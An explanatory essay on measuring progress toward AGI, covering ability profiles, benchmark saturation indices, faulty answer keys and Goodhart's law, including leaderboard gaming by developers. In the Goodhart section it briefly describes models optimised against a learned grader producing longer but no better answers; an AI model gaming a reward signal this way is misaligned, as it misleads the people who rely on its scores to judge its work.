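An ability profile replaces the interrogator's overall impression with a separate score for each of several mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on a century of statistical studies of which test scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

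Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains, each worth 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
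| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
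| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes kinds of tasks and gives examples but does not fix a set of questions. People grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't raise the score just by training on a known list of questions, but two graders may score the same system differently.

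The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which its total of 57 does not show. Much stronger models have since come out, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. An ordinary graduate would score lower, because few people with a degree are equally good at calculus, musical rhythm and rotating shapes in their heads.

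### What an average hides

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a system missing an ability isn't general, however high its average score.

If a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81, which looks close to complete. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so the single 0 makes it 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

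Which mean is better depends on whether lacking one ability holds back the others. Lacking long-term memory plausibly does, because skill at mathematics won't help a system continue a month-long project it can't remember. Deafness need not hold back an engineer's other abilities, but if the engineer scored 0 for auditory processing, the geometric mean would absurdly put their general intelligence at 0. Even the arithmetic mean could not exceed 90.

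The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near zero. Raising the tenth score in the example from 0 to 1 increases the arithmetic mean only from 81 to 81.1, but increases the geometric mean from 0 to about 57. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant so that one zero doesn't make the whole mean zero, which is why GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 despite its 0 for memory storage. The choice of constant is arbitrary but greatly affects the result. Replacing the 0 in the example with 0.0001 would give a geometric mean of about 23.

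Fourati's own measure averages a range of means, from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more heavily. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 falls to 24 from 58, its total in an earlier version of the definition. Fourati notes that 24 is much closer than 58 to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them. Evidence that balanced systems do better at real work than unbalanced systems with the same average would be more convincing.

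### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives no total score. Its framework, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

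Their remedy has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private and independently checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they report what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain that figure is.

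Percentiles compare each score with those of actual people, but ten percentiles together are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, which is true of each faculty separately. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the real share is larger, though it must still be well under half. Such a system would therefore be more evenly capable than most people.

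The framework paper profiles hypothetical systems, partly because several faculties lacked good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Entrants had to build tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one entrant, zxsimon, reports winning the prize for executive functions. In November 2026, Google DeepMind also launched a benchmark of 544 prompts, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of how reliable language models are. Reliability isn't one of the ten faculties, so a score on this benchmark has no obvious place in a profile.

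Other researchers have profiled real systems with their own tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning and object permanence (understanding that hidden objects still exist) were among the weakest. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that leading models matched people on many cognitive functions but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. Scores also varied by 45 points on average between models, compared with 9 points between groups of people. Part of that gap may arise because group averages hide differences between individuals.

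### Levels of AGI and economic value

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system separately for how general it is and how well it performs. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as an emerging AGI.

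With two scales, people can describe progress without first agreeing on when a machine becomes AGI. But a general system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for others to work out. A system might be competent at 60% of the tasks on one list and 40% of those on another, and it would qualify as a competent AGI only by the first list.

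OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." An advantage of this definition is that it refers to tasks people already pay for. The charter doesn't include a scoring method, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested one in 2005. His employment test, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists among many proposals, measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

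Whether machines can do most economically valuable work depends on how the work is counted. If they could do every office job in a country where office jobs make up 40% of employment and 60% of wages, they could do most of the work by value but not by number of jobs. The total also changes as machines improve, because work that becomes cheap loses economic value and people move into other jobs. Physical work such as plumbing and nursing is economically valuable too, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so a machine could be AGI by their definition and fall short of OpenAI's.

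Profit is an even less direct measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. Counting the workers machines have replaced has a similar weakness, because replacement also depends on wages, laws and what customers will accept.

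### Which people, which tools and how much time

A machine's rank depends on who else is in the sample. A program that translates Hungarian into English clumsily but understandably would rank near the top of a representative sample of American adults, because hardly any of them can read Hungarian. It would probably come last among professional translators.

Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing a machine only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. The reference group then changes from task to task, and nobody is skilled at everything. Burnell and colleagues use one sample for all ten faculties, which lets them compare a machine with whole individuals. But the sample leaves out adults who did not finish secondary school, many of whom are plainly intelligent, and it provides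 little information about specialised work. Turing test results also depend on which people are chosen as judges. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its games with online workers but 45% with students, who may have done better because they could ask about campus life.

Researchers disagree more sharply about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory. They take the same view of very long context windows, which let a model read a whole archive of past conversations at once instead of remembering them. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the complete product. They admit that this is awkward, because connecting a model to a calculator would make it more intelligent, and a test of memory for historical events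 would become a test of web search.

A chatbot that looks up every date correctly could therefore do badly on memory under one definition and well under the other. Burnell and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, giving people the same tools as the machine. This makes the comparison fairer, but a person using a search engine isn't being tested on memory either.

Speed matters because a correct answer can come too late to be useful. Burnell and colleagues compare a system that books a flight in one minute with one that needs six hours. They would measure speed alongside the ten faculties without making it one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain, so reaction times, quick copying and drawing circles with a mouse together count as much as all on-the-spot reasoning. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a machine that reasons well but slowly will look better under Burnell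 and colleagues' approach.

### Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test because they already know a great deal about people. To repeat a long string of digits, a person has to hold them all in mind, so their score is evidence about a limited memory that people also use in mental arithmetic. A language model can refer back to the digits in its prompt, so a perfect score may not be evidence about the same ability.

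*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave models tasks from the WAIS-IV, a standard IQ test for adults. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. These abilities correlate in people, so a psychologist who saw this profile in a person would probably suspect poor eyesight or a brain injury. An overall IQ calculated from these scores would be close to meaningless. The test also can't show much further change at these extremes, because a model that already outscores nearly everyone in the sample has almost no room to rise.

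Tests of the same ability can use different tasks, so the ability's name can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for working memory, while the models that took the IQ test were in the top 2% of people. The two studies tested different models, but the tasks probably explain most of the difference. The IQ test measures working memory mainly with digits and arithmetic, while Hendrycks and colleagues also included sounds, images and long films. GPT-5 got both of the points for text but only two of the eight for the other tasks. Among people, someone who is good at one kind of memory task tends to be fairly good at the others, so the choice of tasks matters less.

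In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined more closely whether models behave like people on such tests. They gave 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, text versions of 13 tasks from psychology experiments and compared the results with the original human data. One was the n-back task, in which a person goes through a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one a set number of steps earlier, such as two. Some items are lures, which match an item at a nearby position instead. Like people, models responded to lures more often than to control items. But they also responded far more often than people did to ordinary items that called for no response, a difference that a researcher looking only at the effect of the lures would have missed.

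Hou and colleagues also tested the categories themselves. If memory is a single ability in language models, a model's scores on some memory tasks should predict its scores on other memory tasks better than scores on randomly chosen tasks do. They found that the psychologists' categories had no reliable advantage over random groups of tasks of the same size.

This is a serious problem for ability profiles, which use such categories as their headings. The evidence is limited to 13 tasks and open-weight models, so the categories may work better for other systems or with more tasks. For now, a profile is more trustworthy as a record of which tasks a machine can do than as a diagnosis of its memory or reasoning. To justify a diagnosis, researchers would have to show that scores on the tasks under each heading correlate across machines, as psychologists had to show for people.

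## How benchmarks lose the power to tell models apart

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability can become saturated, and many well-known benchmarks have within a few years of release.

### From chess to research mathematics

According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people had treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but it suddenly mattered less in debates about intelligence after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers also changed what counted as intelligence as their programs succeeded. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so there was a good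 reason to give chess less weight, even if doing so can look like moving the goalposts.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was released in 2009. By 2015, a vision model could classify its objects more accurately than people were estimated to. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was released in 2018, and models passed its human baseline in about a year. A harder version, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019 as a result, and models had passed its human baseline too by early 2021.

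Later benchmarks started from school and university examinations and moved on to questions that only specialists can answer.

| Benchmark | Released | Score at or near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | Above 90% by 2024 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% on a selection of 500 problems (o3, 2025) |
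| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | November 2024 | Under 2% | 97.6% on its hardest tier (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions in many subjects) | January 2025 | 8.3% (o1) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

The September 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which no longer reports MMLU. In the same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, dropped GPQA Diamond from the index because the benchmark was saturated. GPQA Diamond had lasted less than three years, although experts spend half an hour or more on its questions, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. On FrontierMath, models went from answering almost no questions correctly to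 answering almost all of them correctly in less than two years. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, was not part of the original release.

These lifetimes do not get steadily shorter. GLUE saturated faster than GPQA Diamond, largely because models were already fairly good at GLUE's tasks when it came out. But a low launch score doesn't guarantee a long life, as FrontierMath shows.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the HLE benchmark, said that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2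 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held first and second place, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). HLE-Diamond therefore still separates the leading models, although Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% on its reasoning questions and differed only on its knowledge questions.

### An index of saturation

Famous benchmarks might not be typical, so Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, that many others were never widely used, and that progress often came in unforeseen bursts. They did not define saturation numerically.

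*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum score. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. Better models might spread out the scores on a stagnated benchmark again.

Their saturation index compares the best model with the fifth best. It starts from the standard error of the gap between them, which is the typical amount by which the gap would vary by chance if the test used a different sample of similar questions. If the two models score s₁ and s₅, the standard error is

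SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

where m is the number of questions. The index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high.

The formula unusually sets m to the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 89% on a test with 2,500 questions. The formula treats the test as if it had only 50. The standard error is then about 5.9 percentage points, R is 3 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 0.51, and the index is about 0.77, which counts as high saturation. With m set to 2,500, the standard error is only 0.83 points, R is about 3.6, and the index is about 0.000002. The choice of m therefore determines whether the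 same two scores count as high saturation or as a clear separation between the top models.

The choice also matters for real benchmarks. The table below compares the published index for five of them with the value the same formula produces using the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth model | Published index | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
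| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Under 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. Some discount is reasonable because a model's score also varies with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, and extra questions don't remove all of that variation. But a large test still measures small differences better than a small one, and treating 2,500 questions as 50 loses most of that advantage.

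The published value for HLE shows how severe the discount is. Akhtar and colleagues also state the conventional standard, which treats two scores as statistically alike if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. HLE's gap of 11.4 points is only 1.23 standard errors by their calculation, so its top models would count as alike, although Akhtar and colleagues describe the benchmark as separating models well. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, from the company that created HLE with the Center for AI Safety, includes a leaderboard that gives each leading model a margin of error of about 2 points, which is small enough that an 11-point gap is clearly real.

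When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their index is therefore more useful for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either one is saturated.

The index also leaves out half of their definition. It uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a benchmark that models have nearly completed from one on which they are all stuck. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its top models scored only about 79%, which makes it stagnated under the definition.

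### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29. The figure of nearly half at 0.7 or above is rough because the categories depend heavily on the square root, but it agrees with the histories of the famous benchmarks.

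Akhtar and colleagues also tested several common ideas about what makes a benchmark last, including the idea that private test sets, whose questions are hidden from the public and from developers, last longer. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and sensibly conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, one of those four would be saturated instead of two, and nobody could distinguish that from chance.

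The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the most consistent associations with saturation in a statistical model that included all the properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly adjust their models to a fixed test until the scores converge, but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. A simpler possible explanation is that models have improved every year, so old tests are usually easy for them, whether or not anyone has tuned a model to those tests.

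The other consistent association was that benchmarks with more questions had lower index values. This follows partly from the formula. Even with the square root, a test 16 times as large has half the standard error, so the same gap in scores produces a lower index. The advice to write longer tests is still sound, because more questions make a measurement more precise.

Asking for free-form answers did no better than secrecy, since those benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to stay useful longer than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples of tests that had resisted saturation. That list is already out of date, since OpenAI reports 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the first version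 of ARC-AGI.

The study acknowledges most of the weaknesses in its data. Public leaderboards use different test conditions, and many omit recent models. At least one entry also looks wrong, since the study lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198.

### When a plateau means mastery

The index shows that the top scores are close together but not why. Models may have mastered the task, the remaining questions may be faulty, or the test may be too small to reveal real differences. These explanations call for different responses, and more than one can apply to the same benchmark.

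Saturation is good news if a test is valid and the models have mastered its task. For example, it isn't a problem that adults all get full marks on a test of the two-times table. Akhtar and colleagues likewise treat saturation as a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery.

Evidence for mastery has to come from outside the test, and for FrontierMath there is a good deal of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. No proof of this existed before, so the model can't have memorised one. A model that contributes to new mathematics could plausibly also solve nearly every problem on a hard mathematics test without cheating.

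A model can master the questions on a test and still fall short of what a user needs. On the 544-prompt reliability benchmark from Google DeepMind, Kelly reports that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the scoring required success every time across groups of four related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. Repetition alone explains most of that drop, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries succeeds on all four only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The difference between 97% and 99.9% matters to a company that wants software to carry out long chains of steps, but a test with a few hundred questions can barely detect it.

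### Wrong answer keys as a ceiling

A perfect model won't score 100% if the answer key contains errors. If 8% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 92%. Several excellent models would then cluster just below 92%, and people might mistake the errors in the key for a weakness the models share.

HLE has this problem on a large scale. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times each, and reviewers inside the project made the final decision. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or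 the question relied on an unstated assumption.

These figures don't mean that nearly three quarters of HLE's answers were wrong, because reviewers also looked for gaps in a question's wording and flaws in its explanation, and some of the uncertain questions may be fine. The effect on scores shows the damage better. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose text or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

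These results also call for some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models to help find errors. If reviewers sometimes deferred to a model's confident answer, the corrected answers would match the models' answers too often, and scores would rise too much. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made every final decision, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

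HLE's method of choosing questions probably made the problem worse. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and the roughly 13,000 that several leading models got wrong went on to human review. This filter finds hard questions, but it also lets through almost every question with a wrong stored answer, because a model that answers correctly won't match it. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers, and the models failed on all of those and on 15% of the sound questions. The filter would pass 3,500 faulty questions and 9,975 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 26%. Human reviewers would then have to catch thousands of errors in questions that few people can answer.

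HLE's makers have responded with HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep correcting. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for the original once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The September 2026 update also swapped some easy questions for harder ones, so a change in a model's score between versions can reflect better answer keys, harder questions or both. Faulty grading also held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, where some automatic checks rejected working solutions.

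### Tests too small to show a difference

Models can also look equal because a test has too few questions. In OpenAI's comparison of six models on GPQA Diamond, the best scored 96.0% and the fifth best 93.7%. The test has 198 questions, so this 2.3-point gap amounts to four or five of them. The gap's standard error is about 2.2 points even when every question counts, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The models may well differ in their knowledge of science, but these scores are too close to show it.

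A tester would need about 3,600 questions to separate two models that score around 95% and truly differ by one point, using the usual 95% confidence level and treating the models' mistakes as independent. The number is lower in practice because both models answer the same questions and a tester can compare them question by question, but it would still be far more than the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

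Removing easy questions from a benchmark takes less work than writing hard ones, but it does not provide better evidence about which model is stronger. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from its scoring of CritPt v2, a test of 70 research-level physics questions. Seven leading models had solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so its index counts only the other 40. On those, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models still solved all 30 easy questions, their scores on the full test would be about 84% and 78%. Dropping the easy questions widens the gap from 6 points to 11, but the models still differ by the same four or five questions. The new score is easier to read and leaves more room for improvement, but better evidence requires more hard questions.

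### Saturation and gaming

A saturated benchmark has not necessarily been gamed by developers, though saturation is sometimes taken as a sign of gaming. Gaming can cause saturation, since models that have all memorised the answers will all score near the top. But models' scores can also be close together and still reflect ability, and scores on a gamed benchmark can remain far apart after they stop reflecting it.

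Gaming can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the top five models score between 80% and 81% on a test with 1,000 questions, which gives a saturation index of 0.99. If one developer then trains a model on leaked answers and it scores 95%, the gap between the first and fifth models grows from 1 point to about 15, and the index falls to 0.03. Judged by the index, the benchmark can again tell models apart, although its ranking now depends on which models were trained on the answers.

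OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, according to the software company Vellum and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. People might reasonably suspect that this gives OpenAI an unfair advantage. The funding and access are a good reason to want an independent check of OpenAI's 97.6% score, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. They also don't easily explain why two of Anthropic's models scored 87.8% on the same tier.

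A score above the ceiling set by errors in the answer key is better evidence of gaming than a plateau. If the key to a 1,000-question test has 80 wrong answers, a model that always gives the true answer scores 92%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least 50 of the wrong answers. It may have made some of the same mistakes as the question writers, but 50 such coincidences would be hard to believe on a test with free-form answers, so the model had more likely seen the answer key.

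## Why pressure on a score weakens its link to ability

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and they advertise the best scores. The resulting pressure to score well can raise scores faster than ability, even if nobody has seen an answer key. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

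A central bank may notice that a financial quantity rises and falls with spending, and try to control spending by controlling that quantity. Goodhart observed that such a relationship will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." If the bank restricts one kind of lending, for example, lenders can offer another kind, and the restricted kind stops tracking spending. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern pointed out that the more people expect every student to get a good degree, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another.

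### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a goal and the measure used in its place. For a benchmark, the goal is ability and the measure is the score.

The *regressional* mechanism is that choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a company tests many models and picks the top one, that model is probably both good and lucky with the questions.

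In the *extremal* case, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Errors in a benchmark's answer key set a similar limit, above which a higher score means matching more wrong answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the extremal case to extrapolating beyond the available data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional case because the relationship can change suddenly.

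The *causal* mechanism is raising the score without improving the ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a program that learns to grade answers may learn to reward length. A developer who then selects for high grades gets longer answers that are no better.

The *adversarial* mechanism requires someone with a different goal from the person relying on the score. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, a customer who wants the most capable model may choose by leaderboard rank, which gives a developer who wants customers a reason to enter a version built for the leaderboard.

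*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional mechanism does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are reasonable. Gaming a leaderboard requires some method, such as making answers longer, so the adversarial category overlaps with the others. In the regressional case, nobody reacts to the measure, whereas Goodhart's lenders did. But the regressional mechanism matters for benchmarks because it operates whenever somebody picks the highest score, and it is simple enough to calculate.

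### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that a model's score is its ability plus random noise, such as luck in which questions the test contains. Suppose also that ability and noise are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and have the same variance. If a model scores 4 units above average, the best estimate of its ability is

4 × variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise) = 4 × ½ = 2

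units above average. The model could have reached 4 through ability alone, but 2 units of ability and 2 units of luck are a more likely combination, because one large deviation is rarer than two moderate ones.

A longer test needs a smaller correction. If all the noise comes from the choice of questions, a test with four times as many questions has a quarter of the noise variance, and the estimate rises to 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2. The correction doesn't change the order of the models, since a model that scores 4 still has a higher estimated ability than one that scores 3. *Embedded Agency* therefore calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. But the correction requires an estimate of the noise, which most benchmark papers don't provide.

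The correction also assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme abilities, a higher score among the top scorers can mean lower expected ability. For example, suppose models' abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points and their scores are accurate, except that one model in 100 scores 30 points too high because of an accident in its training. A model that scores 10 points above average is almost certainly as able as its score suggests, but one that scores 30 points above average almost certainly had the accident, so its expected ability is only average.

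"Noise" here means anything other than ability that affects the score. The effect of luck with the questions disappears when a model takes a fresh test, but the benefit of a writing style that graders like remains, because similar graders will like it again.

### The best of many tries

A developer can get a higher score through luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations of noise above their true ability. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

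Real variants usually differ in ability too. If their abilities vary as much as the noise does, the best of 27 scores will be about 2.8 standard deviations of noise above the average variant's. Half of that lead will reflect greater ability, and the other half will be noise that makes the model look better than it is.

This kind of selection is central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A 100-point lead means voters would choose the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

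In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests. They found that some developers could test several unreleased variants privately without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

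Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see what developers could gain from private testing. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

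LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also attributed the 17-point difference between the two identical copies to chance, because their margins of error overlapped.

They are right about the identical copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if the margins were the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from chance. LMArena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, presumably because it assumes more votes for each variant. The table shows the average gain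 from luck alone at both noise levels.

| Equally good variants tested | Gain if noise is 5 points | Gain if noise is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 25 points |

Luck alone therefore can't plausibly produce a gain of 100 points from 10 variants, because that would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. But a gain of 10 or 20 points is enough to pass several models where scores are close together.

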